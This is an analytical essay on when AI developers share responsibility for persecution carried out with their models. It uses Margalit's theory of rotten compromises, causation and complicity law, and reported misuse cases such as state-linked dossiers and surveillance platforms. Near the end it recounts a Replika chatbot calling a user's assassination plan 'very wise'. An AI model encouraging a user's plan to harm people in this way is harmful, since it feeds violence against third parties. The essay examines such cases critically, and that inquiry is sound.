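# Causal distance and knowledge in judging the complicity of general-purpose AI developers

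## What does it mean to call an AI developer complicit?

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Suppose a clerk copies out a list of names for a secret police force, and a firm sells the force its filing cabinets. Neither arrests anyone, but few people would judge them alike. Companies that train large AI models fall somewhere between the two. Their models translate, summarise, sort records and write software for almost anyone, including some people who work for governments that persecute part of their own population.

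*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes an operator who had Claude translate, summarise and draft dossiers on religious figures. The operator used a group of accounts that Anthropic believes served Chinese state intelligence. The subjects were Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists in exile and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state calls an evil cult. Each dossier had a space for recording leverage over its subject. Anthropic banned the accounts, and nobody would call the company a persecutor on these facts. But its product helped prepare the files, which raises the question of what else would have to be true for the company to share responsibility for what officials did with them.

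### The parties and the wrong

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that its maker did not build for one customer or use. Much of the literature uses "foundation model" to mean nearly the same thing. As a rule of thumb for regulators, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. For judging complicity, the model's range of uses matters more than the amount of computation. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), a study by the nonprofit consultancy BSR, points out that a model's uses are probably still undetermined while its developer is building it. Training a model is therefore weak evidence of the developer's attitude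 to any particular government, and the act to judge is usually the later decision to let someone use the model.

The developer is the company that trains the model and supplies it, directly or through a partner. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, for instance by training it further on specialised material. The European Commission treats a downstream developer as a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and even then it has to document only its own changes. A contractor that adapts a model for a police force will seldom come near that threshold. The contractor is a separate party from the company that trained the model, though it may well be complicit too, and more plainly so.

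The recipient is the person or body that gets to use the model, and the principal wrongdoer, who may be someone else, is the one who commits the wrong. Anthropic described a subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and matches individuals against the national biometric registry. The subscriber was the recipient. If the service uses the platform to persecute its opponents, the service is the principal wrongdoer, even though it may never have used Claude itself.

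Article 7(2)(g) of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, defines persecution as the "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights contrary to international law by reason of ...". Rude treatment at a passport office is not persecution because it is not severe enough. Jailing people at random is severe, but it does not meet the definition either, because the victims are not chosen for their group identity. For the court to try persecution as a crime against humanity, it must also be connected with another crime within the court's jurisdiction or another act listed in the article, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment. It must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the accused must know of the attack. Moral argument can use the definition without these additional requirements, since a government can strip people of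 their rights for their faith on a scale too small for the court to try.

### A ministry and a religious minority

Suppose a security ministry persecutes a religious minority. It jails preachers and ordinary believers without trial and closes their meeting houses because of their religion. The ministry wants to use a general-purpose model to translate letters and sermons from the minority's language, match the names in them against residence and travel records, and draft the summaries and detention papers that its officers sign. It would also use the model for its work investigating burglaries and issuing passports.

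The ministry is hypothetical, but the tasks it wants done have real precedents. The religious-affairs desk that Anthropic found was translating and drafting. For record matching, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a warning system that would compare transport bookings with police records and flag travel by people classed as high-risk and related to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

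The ministry is a hard case because it uses the model for ordinary tasks. Hospitals also match records, law firms translate letters, and every office drafts documents. An arms maker can at least identify what in its product kills. The AI developer cannot exclude the ministry simply by removing dangerous abilities, because a model that could do none of these tasks would be of little use to anybody.

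### What a judgment of complicity needs

A judgment of complicity has to establish another party's wrong, a contribution to that wrong, and the contributor's state of mind towards it. Criminal lawyers call the contribution the *actus reus* and the state of mind the *mens rea*, or guilty mind. A Commonwealth text on international criminal law explains *actus reus* as "wrongful act", which fits murder better than it fits assistance, because an act that helps someone commit a wrong can be innocent in itself. Whether translating a letter is wrongful, for example, depends on who wants it translated and why.

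Complicity requires that another party actually committed a wrong, which is easy to assume without evidence. OpenAI banned the user who wanted the Uyghur warning system, but could not confirm that any Chinese government body had ever used such a tool. If the proposal was never carried out, the plan was still vile, but ChatGPT's paragraphs did not contribute to any persecution. In that case the developer may deserve criticism for carelessness, but it was not complicit.

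To make a developer complicit, a contribution has to further the wrong itself, not merely help the wrongdoer. A model that rewrites the ministry's instructions for passport applicants helps a persecutor without directly furthering the persecution. It does further the persecution if it translates a letter that is then used to imprison the letter's author. Real cases are harder to classify, because money and staff time that the ministry saves on passports can go to the prisons, and because outsiders may not know which of its offices sent which request. Still, a charge of complicity is incomplete if it names only the customer and not a use of the model.

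Someone who helps with a wrong may want it to happen, know that their help will contribute to it, suspect that it will, or have no idea. Courts have disagreed about where on that scale liability for aiding a crime begins, with some requiring only that the helper know and others that the helper act in order to assist. For an AI company, it is also unclear whose knowledge counts. Anthropic admitted that in one of its Chinese state-security cases Claude had complied across many sessions without intervention. Claude, which can read Chinese well, processed every word of those sessions, but quite possibly no employee saw any of them at the time. It would be odd to say that the company knew what was happening just because its software had processed the sessions, but equally odd to let it plead ignorance indefinitely when it holds the records.

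### Liability, blame and a reason to refuse

People who call a company complicit may mean that a court could hold it liable, that it deserves moral blame, or that it should not make the sale. Arguments about AI developers easily shift from one claim to another, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

Legal liability depends on a particular court's rules and on whom that court can reach. Unless the UN Security Council refers a situation to it, the International Criminal Court can act only if the conduct took place in a state that accepts its jurisdiction or the accused is a national of one. Two executives might sell the same model to the same ministry with the same knowledge, yet only one could be tried there because of their different nationalities, which have no bearing on who behaved worse. So "no court would convict" is a poor answer to moral criticism, and moral outrage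 is an equally poor basis for predicting a conviction.

A developer's blame depends on what it did and what it knew or should have known at the time. A reason to refuse supply concerns what the developer does next, and it takes less to establish. If the developer sold to the ministry in good faith and learned about the prisons a year later, it might bear little blame for the first year and still have a strong reason not to renew. The mere risk of a crime can be a reason to refuse before anyone has committed one. Other reasons may outweigh it, for instance if the ministry's ambulance dispatch ran on the same contract. In the gravest cases, the developer may have to refuse regardless of any competing reasons, as when the deal would be what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a rotten compromise, an agreement that establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation.

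In its dispute with the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), Anthropic refused a demand for reasons other than legal liability. The facts come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Since the demand covered only lawful uses, fear of aiding a crime can hardly explain the refusal. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI had changed what surveillance could do in ways that existing law did not address. The government then barred its agencies from using Anthropic's products,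 which the judge held to be unlawful retaliation. The judge did not have to decide whether supplying the model on the department's terms would have made Anthropic complicit in anything, and Anthropic did not have to decide this in order to refuse.

### How a model reaches its recipient

How much a developer can know, and whether it can act on what it knows, depends heavily on how it supplies its model. The European Commission counts programming interfaces, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications among the ways of placing a model on the market. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the Commission's guidelines, adds physical copies and copies onto a customer's own infrastructure. The main difference between these routes, for present purposes, is who runs the computers.

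When an official in the ministry uses a consumer app, each request goes to machines that the developer operates or rents, so the developer can scan the text, have the model refuse, and close the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. But the developer sees only the conversation. It may have to guess the person's employer and country, and it can't track the answer once the user has copied it into a file. With the Uyghur proposal, OpenAI could read the request and ban the user, but it couldn't follow the document any further.

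An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The developer still runs the model and can still cut the customer off, but a business may now stand between the developer and the person who benefits. If the ministry buys record-matching software from a local firm that relies on the API, the developer may see names and addresses sent from the firm's account, but nothing about prisons. Some intermediaries hide their customers on purpose. Anthropic has described proxy services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, including one network of more than 20,000.

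Under a cloud contract, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google hosts the model and sells access to its own customers. How much the developer can see and control then depends on its agreement with the host. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) examined 30 developers' rules for using their models and found it unclear how far contracts with such partners alter those rules. Amazon's cloud then carried models from seven developers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, and Klyman saw little evidence that hosts were enforcing other companies' lists. The developer can press its partner to act against the ministry or, as a last resort, withdraw the model from the platform, which would also cut off many innocent customers.

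Installation on a classified network takes away most of a developer's remaining ability to detect and stop misuse. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. According to the court order, safeguards on the commercial version of Claude detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot change the model's behaviour. The court called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit". If the ministry had a model on these terms, the developer could write a ban on religious persecution into the contract but would have no technical means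 of learning that the ministry had broken it. The developer could decline to renew the contract, or sue if someone told it about the breach.

A custom model can travel by any of these routes, but it differs from other models in that the developer must learn something about the customer's work before delivery in order to adapt the model to it. Even a small adjustment can require this. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, which it could not have done without some idea of what that mission required. The developer's best chance to stop a custom model is to decline to build it. Once the customer runs the model on a closed network, the developer may know nothing about what it is doing,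 despite knowing exactly what it built.

Developers have the least control over how a model is used when they release its weights openly. They publish the model's numerical parameters, and anyone with suitable computers can then run and change the model. Twelve of the 30 developers that Klyman studied had released their main model this way. These developers have few ways to monitor use and cannot switch off a downloaded copy. Most attach licence terms, but these may not be binding, because it is uncertain whether copyright law protects model weights. Klyman expects private companies to comply anyway for fear of a lawsuit, but that fear is unlikely to deter a ministry that jails people without trial.

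A determined recipient can also combine a developer's model with other models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described actors who switched to open-source models after the company's safeguards and bans made Claude too troublesome. The consultant in Mali didn't need to switch, because the surveillance platform had run on local models on the customer's premises from the start. The consultant used Claude to help design and write the software. Anthropic ended that help when it closed the account, but the platform still went into service.

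## When does dealing with a persecutor become a rotten compromise?

Avishai Margalit argues that nobody should make a rotten compromise, even for the sake of peace. He made the argument in lectures at Stanford, published as *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), and expanded it in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009). He had treaties and constitutions in mind rather than software contracts, but if some deals with a persecutor are wrong whatever good they might do, a developer needs to know whether its own could be one of them.

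### What makes a compromise rotten

A rotten compromise establishes or maintains what Margalit calls an inhuman regime, one that combines cruelty with humiliation. In the lectures, he defines cruelty as a pattern of behaviour that wilfully causes pain and distress, and humiliation as treating human beings as if they were not human. Both must be lasting features of the political order, so one brutal police raid does not make a regime inhuman.

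Margalit singles out this combination because he thinks morality governs how people should treat each other simply as human beings. A regime that treats some people as less than human attacks the basis of morality, whereas an ordinary injustice only breaks one of its rules. A Dutch review, *Avishai Margalit, On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, repeats his comparison with basketball, where a game can continue after a foul but not after someone smashes the baskets.

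A deal can be morally objectionable without being a rotten compromise. In the book's introduction (also in the German edition, *Über Kompromisse*, 2011), Margalit mentions shady deals, which have dubious motives; bad deals, which exchange something of real value for trinkets; and shabby deals, which exploit the weaker side's vulnerability. These deals may be justified if the alternatives are bad enough. Nothing justifies a rotten compromise, though people who make one may sometimes have an excuse. A shabby deal wrongs the weaker party to it, whereas the victims of a rotten compromise are usually people who had no part in making it. A developer could therefore charge the ministry a fair price and still make a rotten compromise.

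Margalit generally favours compromise, including compromises that secure peace at the expense of justice. He defines rotten compromises narrowly and prohibits them "come what may". In the lectures he admits that this is an overstatement, and that one may accept a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. *The limits of compromise* (Wendt, 2024) quotes an example from Margalit's book. Adolf Eichmann, on behalf of the SS, offered to spare a million Hungarian Jews in return for ten thousand trucks, and Margalit would not have called it rotten for the Allies to accept. Trade or profit could never have justified supplying the trucks.

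### The Constitution and the Congo

The framers of the US Constitution accepted slavery in order to form the union. The Constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over people who had escaped from slavery elsewhere. Margalit asks whether this agreement helped to maintain slavery. With hindsight, he thinks the union probably did more to undermine it, but he judges the framers morally by what they could believe in good faith at the time. In his view, even a sincere belief that union would end slavery was not enough unless they could expect it to end within a generation. He calls this the "desert generation" test, after the Israelites who wandered with Moses and died before reaching the Promised Land. The test reflects his view that nobody may sacrifice one generation's lives for the benefit of the next.

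The year 1808 was just about within a generation, but the clause covered only imports and freed no one who was already a slave. In a talk about the book in December 2009, Margalit compared slavery in the Constitution to a cockroach in soup, which spoils the whole bowl, rather than a fly in ointment, which can be picked out so that the ointment is still usable.

The Congo is closer to a commercial case. King Leopold II of Belgium ran it as his private property until 1908. His regime enslaved the population and, by the figures Margalit uses, killed half of it, eight to ten million people. In 1884 and 1885 France and the United States recognised Leopold's rule in return for trade advantages. According to Martin Ewans, who has written on Leopold's campaign for recognition, the Americans got a promise of free trade and the French a "right of preference", in effect first refusal on the territory.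 Margalit considers the treaties thoroughly rotten, even though neither government enslaved anyone in the Congo and what they supplied was recognition, which, like a general-purpose model, is useful for almost anything a government wants to do.

That verdict is harsher than his treatment of the American framers would suggest. In 1885, most of Leopold's rule was still to come, and Ewans notes that the American recognition involved much misunderstanding, deliberately induced or not. If the framers' good-faith judgment matters, so does what the two governments could have foreseen about Leopold.

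### Is a sale a compromise at all?

A developer could object that it has not compromised with anybody, and Margalit would partly agree. A full compromise in his sense breaks a deadlock. Each side gives something up without coercion from the other and recognises that the other has a legitimate point of view. In the 2009 talk, he said that people who settle on a price for a pair of shoes have made an agreement, but nobody would call it a compromise. A standard subscription to a model is more like the shoe sale, because it contains no promise about how the ministry will treat the minority and the developer need not have any opinion on the matter. Margalit's theory also concerns political communities, which companies are not, although he dismisses a similar point about Leopold, who was legally a private owner.

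Wendt's criticism of Margalit mostly rules out this escape. Some objections to a proposal concern what it would do and would hold even if everybody agreed to it, while others arise only because the parties disagree and have to compromise. The objection to maintaining an inhuman regime is plainly of the first kind, so Wendt concludes that the ban on doing so is an ordinary moral restriction, like those against killing and lying, and not a special limit on compromise. Wendt means this as a criticism of Margalit's theory, but it also extends the ban to suppliers. If helping to keep the prisons running is wrong as part of a negotiated settlement, doing so for a monthly fee is no better.

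Margalit also warns against agreeing "even passively" to such a regime. Komar (2024), in *Примус до миру та гнилі компроміси*, a Ukrainian review of the book, says the passive parties include a silent partner, who abandons the victims without protest, and a sleeping partner, who only helps to get the agreement signed. Both share responsibility, but they are involved in an agreement that decides the victims' fate, so the distinction does not show that an ordinary vendor is in the same position.

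### What it takes to maintain a regime

A government can persecute people without being inhuman in Margalit's sense. In 2009 he declined to call clerical rule in Iran an inhuman regime, though he thought it might be turning into one. If the ministry's prisons are cruel and degrading enough for the regime to qualify as inhuman, whether the developer may supply the ministry depends on what counts as "maintaining" the regime, which can be read in at least three ways.

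The ban on rotten compromises is far too easy to evade on its narrowest reading, which covers only agreements whose terms sustain the cruelty. The Constitution's clause on escaped slaves is a clear example of such an agreement, because obeying it meant sending people back into slavery. A contract to match the names in believers' letters against residence records, so that the ministry can find and jail them, would be rotten for the same reason. But a contract for "translation and document services" would not be, even if both sides knew exactly which documents the ministry had in mind. Margalit counts slavery as part of the constitutional bargain even though James Madison kept the word "slave" out of the text.

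On the broadest reading, any dealing that in fact helps to sustain the regime is rotten. The staff time saved on passports, or any popularity the ministry gained by solving burglaries, would be enough to rule out the sale. This reading would also rule out selling the ministry electricity or paper. A supplier that knew nothing about the prisons would have no defence, since only the effects count. Margalit accepts that signing a treaty with a regime, or even negotiating with it, gives it legitimacy. David McCabe, reviewing the book in Commonweal, points out that if legitimacy helps to maintain the regime, Margalit has in effect banned all agreements with inhuman regimes, yet he thinks that the Allies were right to join Stalin against Hitler. A government might reasonably adopt such a broad rule as a policy of sanctions, but it is hard to believe as an account of which deals are wrong come what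 may, because it would condemn almost any trade with the country.

The ban makes more sense if it applies to dealings that support the persecuting practice itself, whatever the contract calls them and whichever office handles them. The developer then must not help the ministry translate believers' letters for use as evidence against them, trace the people named in the letters or draft their detention papers. It can weigh the burglary and passport work like any other business. But if passport clerks use the model to pick out believers and refuse them travel documents, the passport work is part of the persecution too.

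This reading fits Margalit's views on Stalin reasonably well. He defends the wartime alliance, which must have helped the Soviet regime to survive, but condemns the forced return of Soviet prisoners of war and refugees under the Yalta agreement. John Gray recounts in The New York Review of Books that this put more than two million people back under Stalin's control. The fit is imperfect because Margalit defends the alliance on the grounds that Hitler was a different kind of evil, since Nazism rejected the idea of a shared humanity, and because he also condemns Yalta for accepting Stalin's rule over Eastern Europe. Gray doubts the distinction between the two regimes, since Lenin too had placed whole classes of people outside morality. A developer would find it even harder to sort its customers by the philosophy behind their cruelty, which is another reason to look at what they will do with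 the model.

A general-purpose model complicates matters because one contract may cover all the ministry's work. If the developer knows that officers will use the service to prepare detentions, Margalit's cockroach metaphor applies, and the innocent work under the same contract does not redeem the deal. The developer has to reliably exclude the detention work or turn down the whole contract. On a closed network, where it can neither see nor block any use, it probably has to turn the contract down.

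### Giving up restrictions to win the contract

Suppose that the developer's standard terms forbid using the model to track people by religion, and the ministry refuses to sign. After months of stalemate, the developer deletes the clause, and the ministry agrees to pay more and to accept a ban on using the model to control weapons. Governments do ask for such changes. The US Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions, though in a very different setting. The deal with the ministry has nearly everything Margalit looks for in a real compromise. There was a deadlock, each side gave something up, and the developer accepted that the treatment of the minority is the ministry's own business. But if the ministry wanted the clause gone so that it could find and jail believers, the deal is also rotten on any reading of "maintain".

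Other concessions may be merely spineless. A developer that drops its rule against writing campaign speeches, for example, has not helped to imprison anyone. If the ministry had arrested the company's local staff and demanded the deletion, the deal would be closer to extortion than to compromise, and Margalit admits that he has no general method for judging coerced deals. It also matters who made the concession. Kirshner (2018) criticises Margalit for treating agreements between leaders as if their citizens had reached them. Similarly, engineers who had fought to keep the clause could fairly complain if critics blamed everyone at the company equally.

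A competitor that had never adopted such a clause would have nothing to give up, but its sale would be no more acceptable for that reason, since both companies would be supplying the same tool to the same ministry. The deleted clause is mainly evidence of what the developer knew. The developer had foreseen this use and thought it wrong, and it learned in the negotiations that the ministry objected to the ban, while the competitor might be able to plead ignorance.

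### An absolute ban on help of any size

A developer's model might translate one letter for the officers who prepare detentions, or it might run their entire records system. Philosophers such as Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute ban. Wherever one draws the line for "maintaining" a regime, two almost equal contributions will fall on opposite sides of it, and the developer must refuse one whatever the consequences but can bargain over the other.

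Starr reports in *Cockroaches and Compromise* that the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson make a similar complaint about time, finding Margalit's one-generation limit arbitrary. They would support other compromises that ease inhumane conditions or make the regime less likely to survive, and they think he offers at most a guide, not an absolute rule. Wendt reaches a related view from Margalit's own exceptions, and treats the ban as a strong restriction that gives way when keeping to it would have sufficiently worse consequences.

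Starr defends Margalit's absolute language for its effect on negotiators. In Starr's view, a statesman who has absorbed Margalit should tremble before signing, while Gutmann and Thompson, who ask mainly whether a deal improves on the status quo, leave no sense that anything is taboo. The argument has some force for companies, because a sales team can always find an improvement to point to. But it shows only that believing in an absolute ban is useful. Gutmann and Thompson could accept that without thinking the ban is correct.

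A better reply is that the ban need not depend on how much the help adds. Bribes also vary in size, but a judge should refuse a small one as firmly as a large one, because the wrong lies in what the judge agrees to do. Likewise, the developer should refuse any work on the detentions, however small its share. The size of its share still affects how much blame it deserves if it agrees. This reply works only if the ban covers support for the persecuting practice, rather than any effect that helps the regime. Under the broader ban, the developer may have agreed to nothing objectionable, which leaves only the amount of help to judge.

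The exception for preventing worse cruelty would still apply. If the ministry offered to free a thousand prisoners in return for the software, the developer could consider whether the exchange would prevent much worse cruelty than it supported, but it could not count its revenue or shorter passport queues in the exchange's favor. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) calls compromises "dirty" when people ought to make them despite the wrongdoing involved, and this exchange might be one.

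A developer may not know what it is agreeing to, whereas a judge usually recognises a bribe. Hoover (2010), in *Book Review*, objects that Margalit relies on historical cases whose verdicts are already settled, which hides how hard it is to tell at the time whether a deal will maintain an inhuman regime. A developer with a vaguely worded contract and a few press reports about the prisons faces this difficulty. If it knows that the ministry will use the model to jail believers, it should refuse, but Margalit's test does not settle how much suspicion is enough to require refusal.

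## Does the wrongdoer's own choice break the link to the developer?

A developer that knew all about the ministry's prisons could still argue that its model did not jail anyone. Officials decided to persecute the minority, read the translated letters and signed the detention papers, and any of them could have refused. Lawyers call a later event that breaks the causal chain between an act and a harm a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. If the officials' decision counts as one, the developer may seem too remote to share responsibility, whatever it knew.

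### A free choice by someone else

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If one person creates a situation and a second exploits it to do harm, the first is normally not responsible as long as the second person's intervention was "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two were not acting in concert. A clerk who signs an order at gunpoint does not act freely, and a nurse who injects poison in the belief that it is medicine is not informed, so neither would break the causal link to the first person.

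*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the English criminal courts, describes how the House of Lords endorsed the principle in Kennedy (No 2). Kennedy had supplied a drug to a man who injected himself and died. Because the man had chosen to inject, Kennedy had not legally caused his death. The ministry's officials fit the principle even better than a drug user who craves the next dose, because nobody forces them, they plan their arrests, and they know more about the prisons than the developer does.

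Courts do not always follow the formula. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a suspect who used a hostage as a shield. The police officer who fired the fatal shot acted voluntarily, but the suspect was still responsible for the hostage's death. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who was left in such pain that he obtained euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge thought she had no case to answer for murder. The Court of Appeal disagreed and left the jury to decide whether his decision to die had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

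The article instead uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's approach, in which the link weakens by degrees. The more the second person's act could be expected, the less it weakens the first person's link to the result. Feinberg also considered how strongly the first person had prompted the act. If the slightest stimulus was enough, the act is mainly the responsibility of the person who performed it. In Wallace, both considerations support the link, because an appalling injury led to an understandable decision. They conflict in the developer's case, because a ministry that already jails believers can be expected to use a translation tool on their letters, but the tool did very little to make it want to jail them.

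### Why accomplices need a rule of their own

Even a strict version of the doctrine allows helpers to be held responsible. The English lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended it, wrote that only the last person to make a free choice bears responsibility for the result, but added "along with his accomplices". Sanford Kadish explained in "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985) why the law needs this addition. The law treats people's voluntary acts as their own, so it does not regard one person as causing another's crime in the way that a spark causes a fire. If people were liable only for harm they caused, someone who handed a murderer the gun would go free. Complicity makes that helper answerable for the murderer's crime. The ministry's free choice therefore means that the developer is not the jailer, but the developer could still be an accomplice.

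This route is usually harder for a prosecutor. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) asks why a helper must normally intend to help, or in some courts know that they are helping, when recklessness is enough to convict a person who causes a death directly. He imagines a bedridden employee who gives a career burglar the combination to the employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch some papers. The employee knows that the burglar may come back for the cash, but is not an accomplice under the traditional rule if that happens.

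Kadish doubts that the unpredictability of human choices can justify the rule, since people are often quite predictable. He also thinks a carefully limited law against reckless help need not disrupt ordinary business. He concludes that the rule really rests on an ethic of individualism, the view that people are normally not responsible for what others do. He calls this ethic deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic", though he does not recommend a general change in the law. A developer that points to the ministry's free choice is relying on the same ethic. That argument may protect a reckless company from legal liability, but it is a weak answer to moral blame if the company could easily predict what the ministry would do.

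John Gardner denies that a choice breaks the causal chain merely because it is free. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argues that someone who pays a hitman causes the victim's death through the hitman. The hitman might change his mind, but causally this is like the wind changing after someone has thrown a ball. Gardner accepts that an abnormal act or event can break the chain, but a hitman doing the job is not abnormal. The client is still not the killer, because to kill is to cause a death other than by contributing to someone else's killing, and Gardner analyses torture and enslavement in the same way. In his view, principals and accomplices both change what happens in the world, and accomplices do so through principals.

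This describes the ministry's case well. An officer finds a name in a translated letter and orders an arrest. The developer has arrested nobody, but such arrests are routine at this ministry, so the officer's decision does not break the developer's link to the arrest. Kadish and Gardner disagree about causation, but on both their accounts the developer could be an accomplice, though not the principal wrongdoer.

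### Help that makes no difference

Suppose the officers try the model on a believer's letter, find the translation useless and give the letter to a human translator. For Gardner, this is only a failed attempt at assistance, so the developer is not complicit in what happens to the believer. The case would be different if the officers had used the translation but could have managed without it. Someone who lends a burglar tools has contributed to the burglary even if the burglar could have got in another way.

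Christopher Kutz thinks this requirement is still too strict. In *Causeless complicity* (2007), a reply to Gardner, he discusses an Alabama judge named Tally, whose brothers-in-law set out to kill a man named Ross in the 1890s. Tally telegraphed an operator not to deliver a warning to Ross. The court held that depriving Ross of "a single chance of life" was enough, even if he might not have taken it. Kutz accepts that Tally was complicit but denies that this shows causation, because Ross might have died anyway. In his view, the help must be of a kind that could have contributed to the crime, but it need not have done so.

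Kutz is mainly concerned with the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending abusive interrogation after the attacks of September 2001. Much of the abuse would probably have happened without their approval, but he still thinks they abetted it. The lawyers supplied only text, as a developer's model does, so his view suggests that a developer could also be complicit.

Kutz holds that a helper is tied to the crime by a state of mind directed at both the helper's own act and the principal's. In his book *Complicity* (2000), he explains this through shared projects, arguing that people who intentionally take part in one are accountable for what they do together, regardless of how much difference each of them makes. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden, in which so many airmen took part that hardly any of them individually affected the outcome.

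Whether a developer shares a project with the ministry depends on how one describes the project. Both parties to a contract want the service to work, but a telephone company does not join in all its customers' plans by keeping the lines open. Similarly, a developer that sells the ministry a standard subscription need not adopt any of its aims. But if the developer's engineers work alongside the detention unit and judge their own success by how many believers the record matching finds, then on Kutz's view they have joined the search for believers, because they intend to do their part in it. This holds even if they privately dislike the search and are thinking mostly about their salaries.

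So Kutz's theory can count a developer as complicit if it joined in the persecution, even if its software turned out to be useless. The theory does not cover an ordinary vendor that has no shared aim and whose product contributed nothing, because nothing connects that vendor with the believers' imprisonment. Gardner's requirement seems right for such a vendor, so a critic needs evidence that the ministry used the model against believers.

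### How people judge indirect harm

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary people draw these distinctions. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland report experiments using stories about a cart that rolls down a hill and injures a man called Tom. In one story John pushes the cart, and in another he fails to stop it. In a third he removes a rock that would have stopped it, and in a fourth he puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape. In half the versions John knew Tom would be hurt, and in the other half he could not have known.

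In the first experiment, 240 American online workers each read one story and said whether John had done harm or allowed it. Answers for the two rock stories fell between the answers for the other two stories. A second group of 240 could also choose "enabling harm". When John knew what would happen, 53 per cent chose it for the story in which the rock blocked Tom, and 37 per cent for the story in which John removed the rock. When he did not know, 77 and 63 per cent chose it. In a third experiment, on who should pay compensation, participants treated a culpable enabler more like someone who had done harm, and an innocent enabler more like someone who had allowed it.

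The third result suggests that a supplier's knowledge matters a great deal to people. But people may have chosen "enabling" partly as a milder word for causing harm without being to blame, since 53 per cent also chose it when John innocently pushed the cart himself. The stories also include no second person who decides to hurt Tom, so they cannot show whether such a decision would reduce John's responsibility.

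Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, did put another decision-maker in between. They asked 518 people in Kentucky to rate a drug company's conduct from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10 (very unethical). Each person read one version of the story.

| What the company did | Average rating when people read one version (518 people) | Average rating when people compared all four (43 people) |
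|---|---|---|
| Raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $9 | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Did the same, knowing in advance that the firm would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid the firm to sell the drug at $9 on its behalf | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw only one version were more lenient whenever the company acted through another firm. Telling them that the company had known about the price rise made no statistically significant difference. People who compared all four versions were lenient only when the story left the company's knowledge and control unclear. In another experiment with 142 people, the average rating of a knowing sale rose from 4.40 to 5.42 when participants first considered that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity.

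Paharia and colleagues regard the leniency as a bias, and the comparison supports them. When people reflect, they seem to care about an intermediary mainly as a sign that the company knew or controlled less. A newspaper reader who learns about one developer and one contractor is more like the people who saw only one version, and may judge the developer too leniently. Still, only 43 people made the comparison, and a price rise is very different from imprisonment. The buyer of a cancer drug also has far fewer uses for it than a ministry has for a general-purpose model.

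### When software does the work

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. The ministry might tell one to identify everyone connected with an unregistered meeting house and prepare their files. The agent could then divide the job among other agents, which would translate letters, match names and draft detention papers. This puts more steps between the developer and the arrests, and some writers fear that it will obscure who is responsible.

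*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses AI agents that hire people for physical tasks. On the platform RentAHuman, one agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. A person hired in the same way to photograph a meeting house might not know what the pictures were for. The law generally treats someone who unknowingly carries out another's crime as an innocent agent. Since software cannot have a guilty mind either, Krook worries that nobody may be responsible.

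A chatbot can also encourage a crime as a human accomplice would. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion on the Replika app in 2021 that he intended to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". The judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on Replika's liability. Krook thinks a human who wrote the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

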